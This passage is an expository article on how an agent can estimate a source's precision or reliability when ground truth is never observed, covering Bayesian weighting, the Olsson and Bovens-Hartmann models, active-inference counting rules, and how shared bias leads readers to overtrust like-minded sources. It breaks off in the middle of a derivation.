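# Estimating a message source's precision when ground truth is never observed

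## Weighing reports when nobody checks the answer

Much of what people believe rests on reports from others, and these vary in accuracy, so people have to decide how much each report should change their minds. In a criminal trial, a witness may testify that she saw the defendant at the scene. The event will not happen again, the jurors have never heard this witness before, and they will probably never learn whether she was right. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, contrast such singular cases with a new pregnancy test. The maker can try the test on many women, wait, and count how many positive results were correct and how many were false alarms. Later users can use those counts to decide how much to believe the test, but the jurors have no such counts for the witness.

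Whether the defendant was at the scene is a *hidden state*, a fact or quantity that the receiver cannot observe directly. *Ground truth* is the actual value of the hidden state, which someone with access to it could use to check the report. The witness is a *source*, a term that here also covers instruments and computer programs that send reports. The jurors are *estimators*, agents who receive reports and decide how much weight to give each source. An estimator's *own reading* is the evidence it has about the hidden state before it hears the source.

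### Precision, reliability and bias

Suppose the hidden state is how many degrees a sealed tank is above its target temperature. An engineer's gauge shows 0, and a remote sensor reports 2. Both instruments make random errors. The *precision* of a source is the inverse of the variance of its random error, so a sensor with error variance 0.25 has precision 4, and a gauge with error variance 1 has precision 1.

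If the errors are independent of each other, normally distributed (bell-shaped) and centred on zero, Bayes' rule gives a simple recipe for combining the two. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it for a prior belief and one observation: the precisions add, and the new best estimate is an average weighted by precision. For the tank,

$$\frac{1 \times 0 + 4 \times 2}{1 + 4} = 1.6, \qquad \text{with precision } 1 + 4 = 5.$$

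The engineer moves four-fifths of the way to the sensor's figure and ends up more certain than either instrument alone would warrant.

These results all depend on the sensor's precision being 4. If its true precision is only 1, the same as the gauge's, the engineer should have settled on 1.0, with precision 2. Using a weight of 4 gives her an estimate with an error variance of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 of a plain average, while she believes the variance is 0.2. Overestimating a source's precision therefore makes her less accurate and more confident.

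Precision covers only random error. A sensor may also have *bias*, which is error in a consistent direction, such as reading half a degree too high every time. Averaging a hundred independent readings from a sensor of precision 4 reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.05 degrees but leaves the half-degree bias unchanged. An engineer who knows the bias can subtract it, but the formula above does not account for bias, so an engineer who is unaware of it will become very sure of a wrong number.

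For yes-or-no reports the counterpart of precision is *reliability*, the probability $p$ that the source reports the true answer. The simplest models assume that $p$ is the same whether the true answer is yes or no. (The pregnancy test needs two numbers, a rate of true positives and a rate of false positives, and Hahn and colleagues measure its quality by the ratio of the two.) Bayes' rule again becomes an addition once beliefs are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) gives the rule in this form: the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. A "yes" from a source of reliability $p$ has the weight

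$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and a "no" has the same weight with the sign reversed.

A juror who thinks it 20% likely that the defendant was at the scene has log-odds of −1.39. If a witness with reliability 0.8 places him there, her log-odds rise by 1.39 to zero, or 50%. If the witness's reliability is 0.66, they rise by only 0.66, and she reaches about 33%. At 0.5, the testimony doesn't change her estimate. Below 0.5, the weight is negative, so a source known to be wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided the listener knows which kind she has. Reliability is different from the chance that a given report is true. The witness with reliability 0.8 is right 80% of the time, but the juror is only at 50% after hearing the testimony because the claim was unlikely to begin with.

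*Towards Group Learning* (2022) discusses the known result that a group is most likely to reach a correct verdict if it weights each expert's vote by the same logarithm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the expert's reliability. This assumes that the experts err independently and that the group knows their true reliabilities. With these weights, one expert of reliability 0.9 outweighs two of reliability 0.7 who vote the other way, but not three.

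How much harm a wrong estimate of $p$ does depends on how much evidence there is. Hahn and colleagues note that when reports are plentiful and independent, beliefs still converge on the truth as long as the estimator is right about which way the evidence points. Someone who estimates $p$ at 0.66 will reach the truth more slowly if the true value is 0.8, but will converge on the falsehood if it is 0.33. The jurors have only one report, so they can't rely on convergence, and most of their decision is how much weight to give that report.

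### A message as one more observation

The precision-weighted average reappears in *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that researchers now also use to build artificial agents. In this theory, an agent holds a *generative model*, a probabilistic account of how hidden states cause observations. The model consists mainly of prior beliefs about the hidden states and a likelihood, which is the probability of each observation given each hidden state. The agent perceives by using the model to infer the probable cause of an observation. Exact inference is usually too hard, so the agent minimises variational free energy, which is lower when its beliefs predict the observations well and higher when they depart from the prior more than necessary. Agents choose their actions by a related calculation, but weighing reports depends mostly on perception.

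Communication requires only one additional observation channel. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) simulate agents that search a network of locations for an object. Each agent observes its own location, with a probability of 0.8 of being correct, and receives another agent's beliefs as an observation through a separate channel. In the simplest version, the receiver takes these beliefs at face value. It does not estimate the sender's reliability, because the designers fixed that in advance.

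*Federated inference and belief sharing* points out that the environment's hidden states cause what an agent observes for itself, whereas a sender's beliefs about those states cause its messages. A message therefore depends on what the sender could observe and how it interpreted what it observed. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mobile networks run by language-model agents. After an outage, many devices try to reconnect to a neighbouring cell at once and jam its control channels. Ordinary data traffic then nearly stops, and use of the cell's capacity falls below 2%. An agent that has learned only from normal traffic interprets this as an idle cell and recommends switching off a carrier. Its figure is correct and its message arrives intact, but a receiver that acts on the recommendation turns the congestion into an outage.

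So the receiver's model needs a parameter for how closely messages track the states they describe. In active inference, that parameter is the precision of the channel's likelihood. In *Small steps for mankind* (Kastel, Hesp and colleagues, 2023), simulated agents try to persuade one another of an idea, and this precision determines how sensitive an agent is to what its partner expresses. A message shifts the receiver's beliefs a lot if the likelihood is sharp, meaning one state makes that message far more probable than the other states do, but beliefs barely change if the likelihood is flat and the message is about equally probable in every state. For a yes-or-no message, this precision is the witness's $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

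Trust can be read as a precision. In *Trust as Extended Control*, a review of trust between people and robots, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) describe trust as the precision, or confidence, that a person can give to plans that involve someone or something else. They call the proposal "somewhat hypothetical". An active-inference agent attaches a precision to every belief it updates, and they leave open which of these corresponds to trust. They favour the precision of the agent's belief about how the partner will respond to its actions, but they also consider the precision of the likelihood and that of the agent's prior beliefs about which course of action to take.

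The choice matters because these precisions can differ. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) give a simulated investor a separate precision for each of four partners. Each precision rises when the investor had given the partner's actual choice a probability above one half, and falls when that probability was below one half. A partner who defects every time can therefore have high precision. In their simulations, the measure tracked how predictable a partner was (a partial correlation of −0.66 with surprise) and had almost no relation to how well the partner paid (0.09). It reflects confidence in a forecast of someone's behaviour, which can be high even for a habitual liar.

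Trust in a source determines how far its reports move a belief. The precision of the likelihood has the same effect, so it is a natural way to represent trust. In this sense, *trust* is the estimator's current estimate of a source's precision or reliability, which may differ from the true value. Schoeller and colleagues reproduce a well-known chart by Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer in the study of trust in technology, that plots the two against each other. Too much trust leads people to misuse a machine, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused.

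### Judging a source by outcomes or by beliefs

*Outcome-based estimation* sets the trust in a source by counting how often its reports match known outcomes, as the maker of the pregnancy test does. The estimate improves with every pair of report and outcome. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare this method with the alternatives.

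Outcomes can also help indirectly. If earlier studies had established that certain patterns of speech or gaze go with lying, the jurors could look for them in a witness whose own record they do not know. This method still depends on outcomes, since someone once checked those patterns against the facts. With a distant source, such as a climate scientist the listener will never meet, even this may be impossible. Hahn and colleagues see two remaining options. One is to assume some moderate reliability, 0.66 in their simulations, and never revise it. This assumption is somewhat plausible, since people would hardly bother to talk to one another if they were not right more often than wrong.

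A listener can also judge a source by how plausible its reports are, given what the listener already believes. This is called *belief-based estimation*. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of someone who announces that the Earth is flat. The listener should then consider a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable. Both changes follow from Bayes' rule if the listener is uncertain about the claim and the speaker's reliability. Some philosophers have defended this method as the rational response to testimony, and experiments suggest that people use it.

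Von Sydow and colleagues raise an objection to their own distinction. Outcome-based estimation presupposes an outcome that the estimator can trust completely, and that trust needs justification. People infer a pregnancy from seeing a belly, and later a baby, using a good deal of background knowledge. If every observation needs a further observation to confirm it, the result is a regress, and a Bayesian in particular should hesitate to be 100% sure of any contingent fact. Von Sydow and colleagues answer pragmatically that a test of unknown quality still obviously differs from an outcome that, by common standards, people can know.

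If the errors of a source and a reference are independent and unbiased, the average squared gap between their reports equals the source's error variance plus the reference's. When an engineer checks a tank sensor with variance 0.25 against a laboratory thermometer with variance 0.01, the average squared gap is 0.26, and nearly all of it comes from the sensor's errors. When she checks the same sensor against a gauge with variance 1, the average is 1.25, and four-fifths of that comes from the gauge's errors. She can subtract the gauge's share only if she knows how large it is.

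Independence may be the harder condition to meet. An estimator's belief may already incorporate the source's previous reports, or the same mistaken assumption that misled the source, whereas the birth of a child does not depend on what the test showed.

A receiver therefore cannot tell from disagreement alone whether to trust a source more or less. Chergui and colleagues point out that, among their network agents, a peer who disagrees may have data that the receiver lacks, and so deserve more trust, or may have misread data that both of them have, and so deserve less.

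This ambiguity raises three questions about belief-based estimation. The first is how much it favors sources that agree with the estimator. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), simulated social-media users are built to assume that like-minded people provide better information. It remains to be seen how far an estimator would come to favor like-minded sources without that assumption, simply by scoring sources against its own beliefs. The second question is whether the method preserves error. An estimator that starts out wrong will mark down the sources that contradict it, and these may be the ones that could have corrected it. The third is whether comparing sources with one another helps. A second source gives the estimator something besides its own opinion to check against, but the comparison can also mislead. *Where Is the Truth When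 AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reports that, in a test on exam questions, a standard method based on agreement among AI agents ranked a bloc of weak agents first, while a method that allowed for dependence between agents came close to the true order.

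## Estimating a source's precision from its agreement with your own belief

How much trust the flat-Earth speaker should lose depends on how sure the listener was of the Earth's shape and how well she knew him. Erik Olsson published an influential rule for this in 2011. After each yes-or-no report, the listener uses one equation to update her belief in the claim and another to update her trust in the source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this rule with its main rival, a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In both models, a report changes the listener's belief and her estimate of the source's reliability, whereas some older Bayesian treatments of testimony update only the belief and keep the reliability fixed.

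### Olsson's rule

A juror is 90% sure that the defendant was at the scene (claim $h$). She has never met the witness and does not know his reliability $x$, so she spreads her belief over all values of $x$ from 0 to 1. The density $\tau(x)$ describes that spread, and its mean $m$ is her trust. Von Sydow and colleagues start their simulations from the Beta(2,1) distribution. Its density, $2x$, makes high reliabilities more probable than low ones, and its mean is 0.667.

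If $P$ is the juror's belief in $h$ and the witness asserts $h$, her new belief is

$$P' = \frac{mP}{mP + (1-m)(1-P)},$$

and her new distribution over the witness's reliability is

$$\tau'(x) = \frac{xP + (1-x)(1-P)}{mP + (1-m)(1-P)}\;\tau(x).$$

If the witness denies $h$, she applies the same equations to the claim "not $h$", which starts at $1-P$.

The equation for belief is ordinary Bayesian updating, with $m$ replacing a known reliability. The equation for trust applies Bayes' rule to $x$. Its numerator is the probability of a "yes" from a witness with reliability $x$, and its denominator is the probability that the juror gave to hearing "yes". Values of $x$ that made the report likely therefore gain weight.

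Suppose the witness denies that the defendant was there. A witness with reliability 0.667 would deny a true $h$ one time in three, so the juror compares $0.333 \times 0.9 = 0.300$ for $h$ with $0.667 \times 0.1 = 0.067$ against it. Her belief in $h$ falls from 0.9 to $0.300/0.367 = 0.818$, and her trust in the witness falls from 0.667 to 0.545. The table shows the results for both answers and for a juror who starts undecided.

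| Belief in $h$ before | Report | Belief in $h$ after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | asserts $h$ | 0.947 | 0.737 |
| 0.9 | denies $h$ | 0.818 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 | asserts $h$ | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | denies $h$ | 0.333 | 0.667 |

If a juror thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, a witness's "yes" can inform her about the defendant but not about how reliable the witness is. At even odds, a good witness and a bad one are equally likely to say "yes".

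A little algebra on the second equation gives the size of the change in trust after an assertion:

$$m' - m = \frac{(2P-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{mP + (1-m)(1-P)}.$$

The juror's trust in the witness changes more when she holds a firmer opinion about the claim, when she is less sure about the witness, and when the report surprises her more. The denial lowers her trust by 0.121, while the assertion raises it by only 0.070, because she expected an assertion with probability 0.63 and so finds a denial more surprising. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel, so before he speaks her expected change in trust is zero. If she had known him for years and her distribution were Beta(200,100), with the same mean but far less spread, the denial would lower her trust only from 0.667 to 0.665.

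The rule works like outcome-based estimation, except that the juror's own belief takes the place of the observed outcome. If a video later showed that the witness was right, her Beta(2,1) would become Beta(3,1), with mean 0.75. If it showed that he was wrong, her Beta(2,1) would become Beta(2,2), with mean 0.5. Without the video, she can only average the two means, weighted by how likely she now thinks each outcome is. After the denial she gives the witness an 18.2% chance of being right, so the average is $0.182 \times 0.75 + 0.818 \times 0.5 = 0.545$.

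This is exact Bayesian inference for a single report. It becomes approximate when the juror applies it repeatedly to the same claim, because each report makes her beliefs about the claim and the witness depend on each other, and the two equations leave out that dependence.

Olsson's model also allows for a source that is usually wrong. If the juror's trust starts at 0.4, an assertion of $h$ lowers her belief from 0.9 to 0.857. Bayesian theory doesn't forbid such starting assumptions, but Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a listener's assumptions alone can decide whether the same testimony counts for or against a claim.

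### Reliable sources and randomisers

Bovens and Hartmann's model, from 2003, has only two kinds of source. A reliable source always tells the truth. A randomiser answers without regard to the truth and says "yes" with a fixed probability $a$, which modellers usually set at 0.5. If the estimator gives probability $r$ to the source being reliable, then an assertion of $h$ changes her beliefs to

$$P' = \frac{P\,[\,r + (1-r)a\,]}{Pr + (1-r)a}, \qquad r' = \frac{Pr}{Pr + (1-r)a}.$$

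Merdes and colleagues illustrate the difference between Olsson's model and Bovens and Hartmann's with two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. Someone picks an urn, and the estimator uses the balls drawn to work out which one it was. In Olsson's model, every ball comes from the chosen urn, but the estimator doesn't know how mixed its contents are. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, one urn is entirely red and the other entirely blue, but the ball may not have come from either urn.

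These two models can give identical results after a single report. Suppose the juror gives the witness a one-in-three chance of being reliable and sets $a$ at 0.5. His average reliability is then 0.667, as before. After an assertion, her belief is 0.947 and his average reliability is 0.737. After a denial, they are 0.818 and 0.545. These figures match Olsson's exactly because a single update depends only on the mean and variance of the juror's distribution over reliability, which are the same in this example.

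The models respond differently to a second report. Suppose the witness places the defendant at the scene on Monday and denies it on Tuesday. A reliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's sense can't contradict itself, so the juror concludes that he is a randomiser and returns to her original 90%. Under Olsson's assumptions, a fairly good witness may simply have made one mistake. If the juror considers both statements together, her belief also returns to 90%, but her trust ends at 0.6, because a middling witness would give one right answer and one wrong one.

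A source in Bovens and Hartmann's model also can't do worse than chance, so the estimator never treats testimony as evidence for its opposite. Merdes and colleagues suggest that if consistent liars are rare, an estimator who rules them out will avoid mistaking honest sources for liars, and her beliefs may be more accurate overall. They accept that real sources seldom answer at random. The randomiser represents how little a listener knows about how an unreliable stranger arrives at an answer.

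The choice of $a$ can matter a lot. By the equation for $r'$, an assertion raises trust only if $P$ is greater than $a$. Suppose the witness picks the defendant out of a line-up of ten people, and the juror had thought it only 20% likely that he was the culprit. Someone guessing would pick him 10% of the time, so $a$ is 0.1, and the probability that the witness is reliable rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If the juror had used the default $a$ of 0.5, that probability would have fallen to 0.17. So a claim that the estimator thinks is probably false can still raise her trust, as long as a guesser would have been even less likely to make it. If an unreliable witness would say "yes" 90% of the time whatever had happened, a juror who is already 90% sure learns nothing about his reliability when he agrees with her.

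Both models assume that the truth of a claim has no bearing on the source's reliability. For example, whether vaccines cause autism doesn't affect how careful a particular speaker is. Merdes and colleagues give an exception, the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias. If that is true, the person reporting it is probably less reliable.

### Numerical reports and the squared gap

When reports are numbers, the estimator can use the size of each disagreement as well as its direction. Suppose the engineer compares her gauge with the remote sensor on many days, while the temperature of the tank varies. She never learns the true temperature. As long as the two instruments' errors are independent and unbiased, she can estimate the sensor's variance by subtracting her gauge's share from the average squared gap:

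$$\hat\sigma_s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t - x_t)^2 - \sigma_x^2.$$

Here $s_t$ is the sensor's report on day $t$, $x_t$ is her own reading, and $\sigma_x^2$ is the error variance of her gauge. The sensor's estimated precision is $1/\hat\sigma_s^2$.

Suppose the sensor's true variance is 1 and the gauge's is 4, so the average squared gap between their readings is 5. If she knows her gauge's variance, she subtracts 4 and gets 1, the sensor's true variance. If she believes her gauge's variance is 1, she subtracts 1 and estimates the sensor's variance as 4, which makes its precision 0.25 instead of the true value of 1.

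She now has the two instruments' precisions the wrong way round. She gives the sensor one-fifth of the weight, when the best combined estimate would give it four-fifths. Her estimate has an error variance of 2.6, whereas the best weighting would have given 0.8 and copying the sensor would have given 1. She calculates her variance as 0.8, so she can't detect the mistake from her own calculation.

If she underestimates her own error variance, she attributes the same amount of extra variance to the sensor. A constant bias in her gauge also inflates the sensor's estimated variance, because the square of the bias adds to the average squared gap. If she overestimates her own variance, she will trust the sensor too much. She can detect this mistake from the data only when it is large enough to make the sensor's estimated variance negative. For example, if she thinks her gauge's variance is 7, the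 estimate for the sensor is −2.

Even an engineer who knows her gauge's variance exactly needs a lot of data. With normally distributed errors, the standard error of the estimate is the total variance times $\sqrt{2/n}$. After 50 comparisons it is 1.0, as large as the variance she is trying to estimate. If she used a laboratory thermometer with negligible error instead of her gauge, the standard error would be 0.2. She would need 25 times as many comparisons to match that with her gauge.

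### Learning by counting in active inference

Active-inference agents can learn a channel's likelihood from experience, and with it how much to trust a source. For a channel with a few possible messages, the likelihood is a table with one row for each message and one column for each hidden state. Each cell holds a positive number called a Dirichlet count, after the distribution that extends the Beta to more than two options. Dividing a count by its column total gives the probability of that message in that state.

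If the agent knew the hidden state when a message arrived, it would add 1 to the matching cell. When it does not know, it divides the 1 across the row in proportion to its belief in each state. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes this as accumulating "soft counts". In symbols, after message $i$, the count for state $j$ changes by

$$\Delta a_{ij} = q_j,$$

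where $q_j$ is the agent's posterior probability for state $j$, which already takes the message into account.

This turns out to be very close to Olsson's rule. If the agent assumes the same reliability for both answers, its table reduces to a count of right answers and a count of wrong ones. Start them at 2 and 1, to match Beta(2,1). When the witness denies $h$, the juror's posterior gives him a 0.182 chance of being right, so the counts become 2.182 and 1.818. Her trust is $2.182/4 = 0.545$, the same figure as before. After an assertion, the counts give $2.947/4 = 0.737$, which also matches. (Some active-inference implementations average the logarithm of the likelihood when they compute the posterior, and this gives slightly different numbers.)

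After one report, the two methods give the same level of trust but differ in how certain the agent should be of it. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) notes that the exact posterior over the table is not a Dirichlet distribution, so the counting rule is an approximation. For the undecided juror, Olsson's rule leaves her distribution over the witness's reliability unchanged. Under the counting rule, an assertion changes the counts from 2 and 1 to 2.667 and 1.333, which keeps the mean at 0.667 but lowers the standard deviation from 0.236 to 0.211. She becomes surer of her estimate even though she has learned nothing about the witness, and later reports will change it less.

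Every message adds to the total, whatever its content. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out that an agent therefore grows steadily more confident in its likelihood, which is fine only while the environment stays fairly constant. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston and colleagues limit this by making the counts decay slightly at each update. They cap the total at 32, so roughly the last 32 experiences dominate what an agent has learned. Their agents are also more likely to accept an update if it makes the table more informative, a preference that Olsson's rule lacks.

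This is outcome-based or belief-based estimation, depending on where the posterior comes from. If a later observation reveals the hidden state, $q_j$ is close to 1 for the true state and the counts are ordinary frequencies. If no outcome arrives, the agent scores the message against a posterior formed from its prior, its own observations and the message itself. An agent that is confidently wrong will then add nearly a full count to the wrong cell.

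Friston and colleagues' simulations show that the method can work well without outcomes. Three agents sit back to back while someone moves around them. Each sees about a third of the horizon and hears what the others believe about the person's position, distance and friendliness. The researchers add a "child" that sees and hears the same things as one of the agents but starts with a count of 1 in every cell of its language tables, so words carry no information at first. After 32 episodes of 16 time steps, its tables nearly match that agent's. Nobody tells the child where the person is, and it learns what the words mean by pairing them with its own inferences about the scene.

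The child can do this because it starts with a correct model of how the scene produces what it sees. Friston and colleagues also simulate the reverse case, in which a novice understands the language but can't interpret what it sees. By listening to experienced agents, it learns to see as well as they do in about 64 episodes. A novice that can't use their speech still lacks skilled perception after 512 episodes. In both successful cases, the agent learned to interpret one channel by comparing it with another that it could already interpret.

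However, these agents do not learn whom to trust. Each hears a blend of the others' messages and learns one table for the whole group, so a careless speaker would make the group's messages look less precise. Shah and Pashea use a separate precision for each partner, in a single small simulation with scripted partners and 30 runs per condition. But their investor observes the choices it forecasts, so the simulation does not show how to estimate these precisions without ground truth. The precisions also control only how decisively the investor acts on its beliefs about a partner, not how it updates them.

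### What agreement can determine

In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) use an economic model of news audiences to answer whether unlimited data would solve the engineer's problem with her gauge. Each period has a new hidden state, such as how well masks prevent infection or how much fraud occurred in an election. A person forms her own reading of it through reasoning or direct experience, then hears a source's report. She never learns the true value.

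They measure accuracy by correlation with the hidden state. Call the source's accuracy $\alpha$ and the person's own accuracy $a$ (unrelated to the randomiser's $a$ above). If the hidden state has variance 1 and the source's reports are rescaled to match it, an accuracy of $\alpha$ corresponds to a precision of $\alpha^2/(1-\alpha^2)$. When the errors of the source and the person are independent, the correlation between their readings is

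$$\rho = a\,\alpha.$$

A person who knows her own accuracy $a$ can divide the correlation $\rho$ by it to get the source's accuracy, $\alpha = \rho/a$. If she doesn't know $a$, the source's accuracy is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. For example, if the correlation is 0.3 and her accuracy is 0.4, the source's accuracy is 0.75 and its precision is about 1.3. If her accuracy is 0.6, the source's is 0.5 and its precision is 0.33. If her accuracy is 0.3, the source is perfect. Neither accuracy can be below 0.3, because the other would then have to exceed 1.

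Gentzkow and colleagues show that, however long a person observes, her beliefs within the remaining range stay in the same proportions as her prior. Two people who hear the same reports and have equally good readings of their own could still disagree about the source forever because they began with different opinions of their own competence.

Dividing by $a$ also makes trust very sensitive to the correlation when people's own readings are poor. For someone with an accuracy of 0.1, a correlation of 0.05 implies a source accuracy of 0.5, and a correlation of 0.08 implies 0.8. A small bias that she shares with a source can therefore greatly raise her trust in it.

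Yes-or-no reports have the same problem. If the estimator is right with probability $q$ and the source with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, then their rate of agreement $A$ satisfies

$$2A - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

An agreement rate of 68% fits two people who are each right 80% of the time. It also fits one who is always right and one who is right 68% of the time, or two who are each *wrong* 80% of the time. So you can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the pair do better than chance.

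The engineer may seem able to estimate each instrument's error variance, because both instruments use the same units. If each reading rises by one degree when the temperature does, the covariance of the readings equals the variance of the temperature, and the rest of each instrument's variance is error. Suppose the variance is 14 for the gauge's readings and 11 for the sensor's, and their covariance is 10. She can then infer error variances of 4 for the gauge and 1 for the sensor without knowing either beforehand, and could have caught her earlier mistake.

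But this depends entirely on the degree-for-degree assumption. The same three numbers would arise if the sensor were perfect and the gauge registered only 91% of each temperature change, with an error variance of 4.9. They would also arise if the gauge were perfect and the sensor registered only 71% of each change, with an error variance of 3.9. An engineer may have good reason to assume that her instruments respond correctly, but the assumption is harder to defend for opinions, because a cautious person who averages her evidence with her prior expectations will tend to understate anything unusual.

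Some trust therefore has to come from outside the comparison. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, it comes from the person's assumptions that her own reading is unbiased and at least weakly related to the truth. If those assumptions are correct and she knows how accurate her reading is, she will eventually learn the true accuracy of every source, even if the reading is poor. If one source is nearly perfect, she can then form nearly perfect beliefs about each new state, even though her own reasoning alone would have told her little. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that the trusted reading could instead come from her mother, scientists, the Bible, or a news outlet in which she has extraordinary faith. They keep this reading distinct from her overall belief, which may already include what the source told her earlier.

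A person who has no reading she trusts in advance never learns which sources to trust. Any series of reports from a source is consistent with hidden states that make it always right, always wrong, or unrelated to the truth, so further reports can't distinguish these possibilities. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, this remains true however many sources she follows, because the model puts no limit on how the sources' errors may be related. If she starts out thinking a source is as likely to report the opposite of the truth as the truth, its reports will never change her beliefs about the hidden states, even if the source is perfect.

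Olsson's rule has the same consequence for yes-or-no claims. If a juror starts each case undecided and hears one statement per case from the same expert witness, her trust in him will stay at 0.667 however many cases she hears, whether he is always right or always wrong.

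## Why agreeable sources are given too much weight

If an estimator's own reading is unbiased and its errors are unrelated to a source's errors, then agreement with the source is good evidence that the source is accurate. Suppose a newspaper reader's judgements of news issues have an accuracy of 0.2 (their correlation with the hidden state). Her judgements will correlate at 0.16 with an outlet of accuracy 0.8 and at 0.06 with one of accuracy 0.3, so dividing by 0.2 gives her each outlet's accuracy. She needs many issues to do this well. Even after 10,000, her estimate of the better outlet's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, but her mistakes are as likely to favour one outlet as another.

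An outlet can also agree with her for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It may happen to share her bias and print the same thing for every reader. Or it may find out what she believes and shift its reports towards that, which makes it a *sycophantic source*. A reader who scores outlets by agreement will overrate both kinds, but the errors differ in cause and size.

### Sources that share the estimator's bias

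Gentzkow and colleagues give every issue a conservative position, the answer a committed conservative would argue for, and a liberal position, which is the opposite. For example, the conservative position is high on the extent of fraud in the 2020 US election and low on the effectiveness of masks. A source's bias is its correlation with the conservative position, so a liberal source has a negative bias. They focus on the case where the conservative position is unrelated to the truth.

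With all quantities rescaled to variance 1, the reader's own reading $x$ and the outlet's report $s$ are

$$x = a\,\omega + b\,v + \eta, \qquad s = \alpha\,\omega + \beta\,v + \varepsilon,$$

where $\omega$ is the hidden state, $v$ is the conservative position, and $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent random errors. The reader has accuracy $a$ and bias $b$, and the outlet has accuracy $\alpha$ and bias $\beta$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives the correlation between the reader and the outlet:

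$$\rho = a\alpha + b\beta.$$

The reader knows her accuracy but is certain that she has no bias. She therefore attributes the whole correlation to the truth and divides it by $a$, as she would if $b$ were zero. In the long run her trust in the outlet, measured as its estimated accuracy, settles at

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\rho}{a} = \alpha + \frac{b\,\beta}{a}.$$

The extra term is positive when the reader and the outlet lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. More data won't remove it, because it is part of the true correlation. (The formula is safe to use as long as her bias is no larger than her accuracy and the outlet's accuracy and bias, ignoring signs, add up to no more than 1. Outside those limits, she may see a correlation that her assumptions can't explain.)

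The table gives the results for a reader with a conservative bias of 0.15, first when her own accuracy is 0.2 and then when it is 0.6.

| Outlet | True accuracy | Bias | Trust if her accuracy is 0.2 | Trust if her accuracy is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Like-minded | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.475 |
| Opposed | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.225 | 0.125 |

The less accurate reader trusts the like-minded outlet slightly more than the neutral one. She rates its precision at about 2.1, but a source with an accuracy of 0.3 has a precision of about 0.1. She also concludes that the opposed outlet tends to report the reverse of the truth, although it is exactly as accurate as the like-minded one.

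If she has time for only one outlet, she will choose the like-minded one, because readers in this model end up with the outlet they trust most. She estimates the hidden state by multiplying the outlet's report by her trust in it, which gives an error variance of 1.19. Her error variance would be 0.36 if she read the neutral outlet, and 1.0 if she read no news and always guessed the average. But she believes her current error variance is 0.32, so she has no reason to switch.

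Weak evidence makes the overweighting much worse, because dividing by a small $a$ magnifies any shared bias along with the rest of the correlation. The correlation between the like-minded outlet and the reader of accuracy 0.2 is 0.165, of which shared bias contributes 0.105. That 0.105 adds 0.525 to her trust when divided by 0.2, but would add only 0.175 if divided by 0.6. The less accurate reader trusts the outlet too much even though she divides by her true accuracy.

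Gentzkow and colleagues summarise this by saying that small biases can have large effects. This is true of biases that are small in absolute terms, but only if they aren't small compared with the reader's accuracy. In the example, the bias is three-quarters as large as her accuracy. With a bias of 0.02 and an accuracy of 0.2, her trust in the like-minded outlet would be 0.37, which is a minor error. The model is therefore most worrying on subjects where people know very little but still have leanings.

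Gentzkow and colleagues assume that the reader is certain she has no bias. In support, they cite psychological research in which people reason towards conclusions they favour, remember the evidence that supports them, and fail to notice that they do so. Direct experience can mislead in the same way. A voter who sees a well-run polling station may take it as evidence of an honest election, even if she could not have seen fraud from where she stood. The certainty is a simplification, and the main results still hold if the reader admits to a small bias of a fixed size. To correct fully for her bias, she would have to subtract $b\beta$ before dividing, which requires knowing both $b$ and $\beta$.

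A reader's bias does not distort her judgement of an unbiased outlet, because the extra term is zero. Two readers with opposite biases of 0.15 and −0.15 would both give a neutral outlet 0.8, and if all outlets were neutral they would agree about the news. Their judgements diverge when some outlets are partisan. An outlet that repeated the conservative position on every issue, with no information about the truth, would get a trust of 0.75 from the conservative reader and −0.75 from the liberal one. As a reader's accuracy falls towards the size of her bias, her trust in such an outlet approaches 1. Following outlets from both sides does not necessarily correct these errors.

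### How overconfidence follows

Gentzkow and colleagues also consider a reader who is unsure of her own accuracy and can see which position is the conservative one. She then has to explain another correlation, the one between her own judgements and the conservative position. For the reader in the example, this correlation is 0.15, which is her bias. Since she is certain that she isn't biased, she can explain it only by supposing that conservatives tend to be right.

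This explanation can demand too much. If her accuracy were 0.2, the conservative position would have to correlate with the truth at $0.15/0.2 = 0.75$, and the neutral outlet would have to correlate with it at $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$. But the neutral outlet and the conservative position are unrelated to each other, so the shares of the truth's variation that they account for must add up to no more than 1. Here they add up to $0.75^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.2$. The only number she can adjust is her own accuracy. She has to raise it until

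$$\left(\frac{0.15}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.16}{a}\right)^2 \le 1,$$

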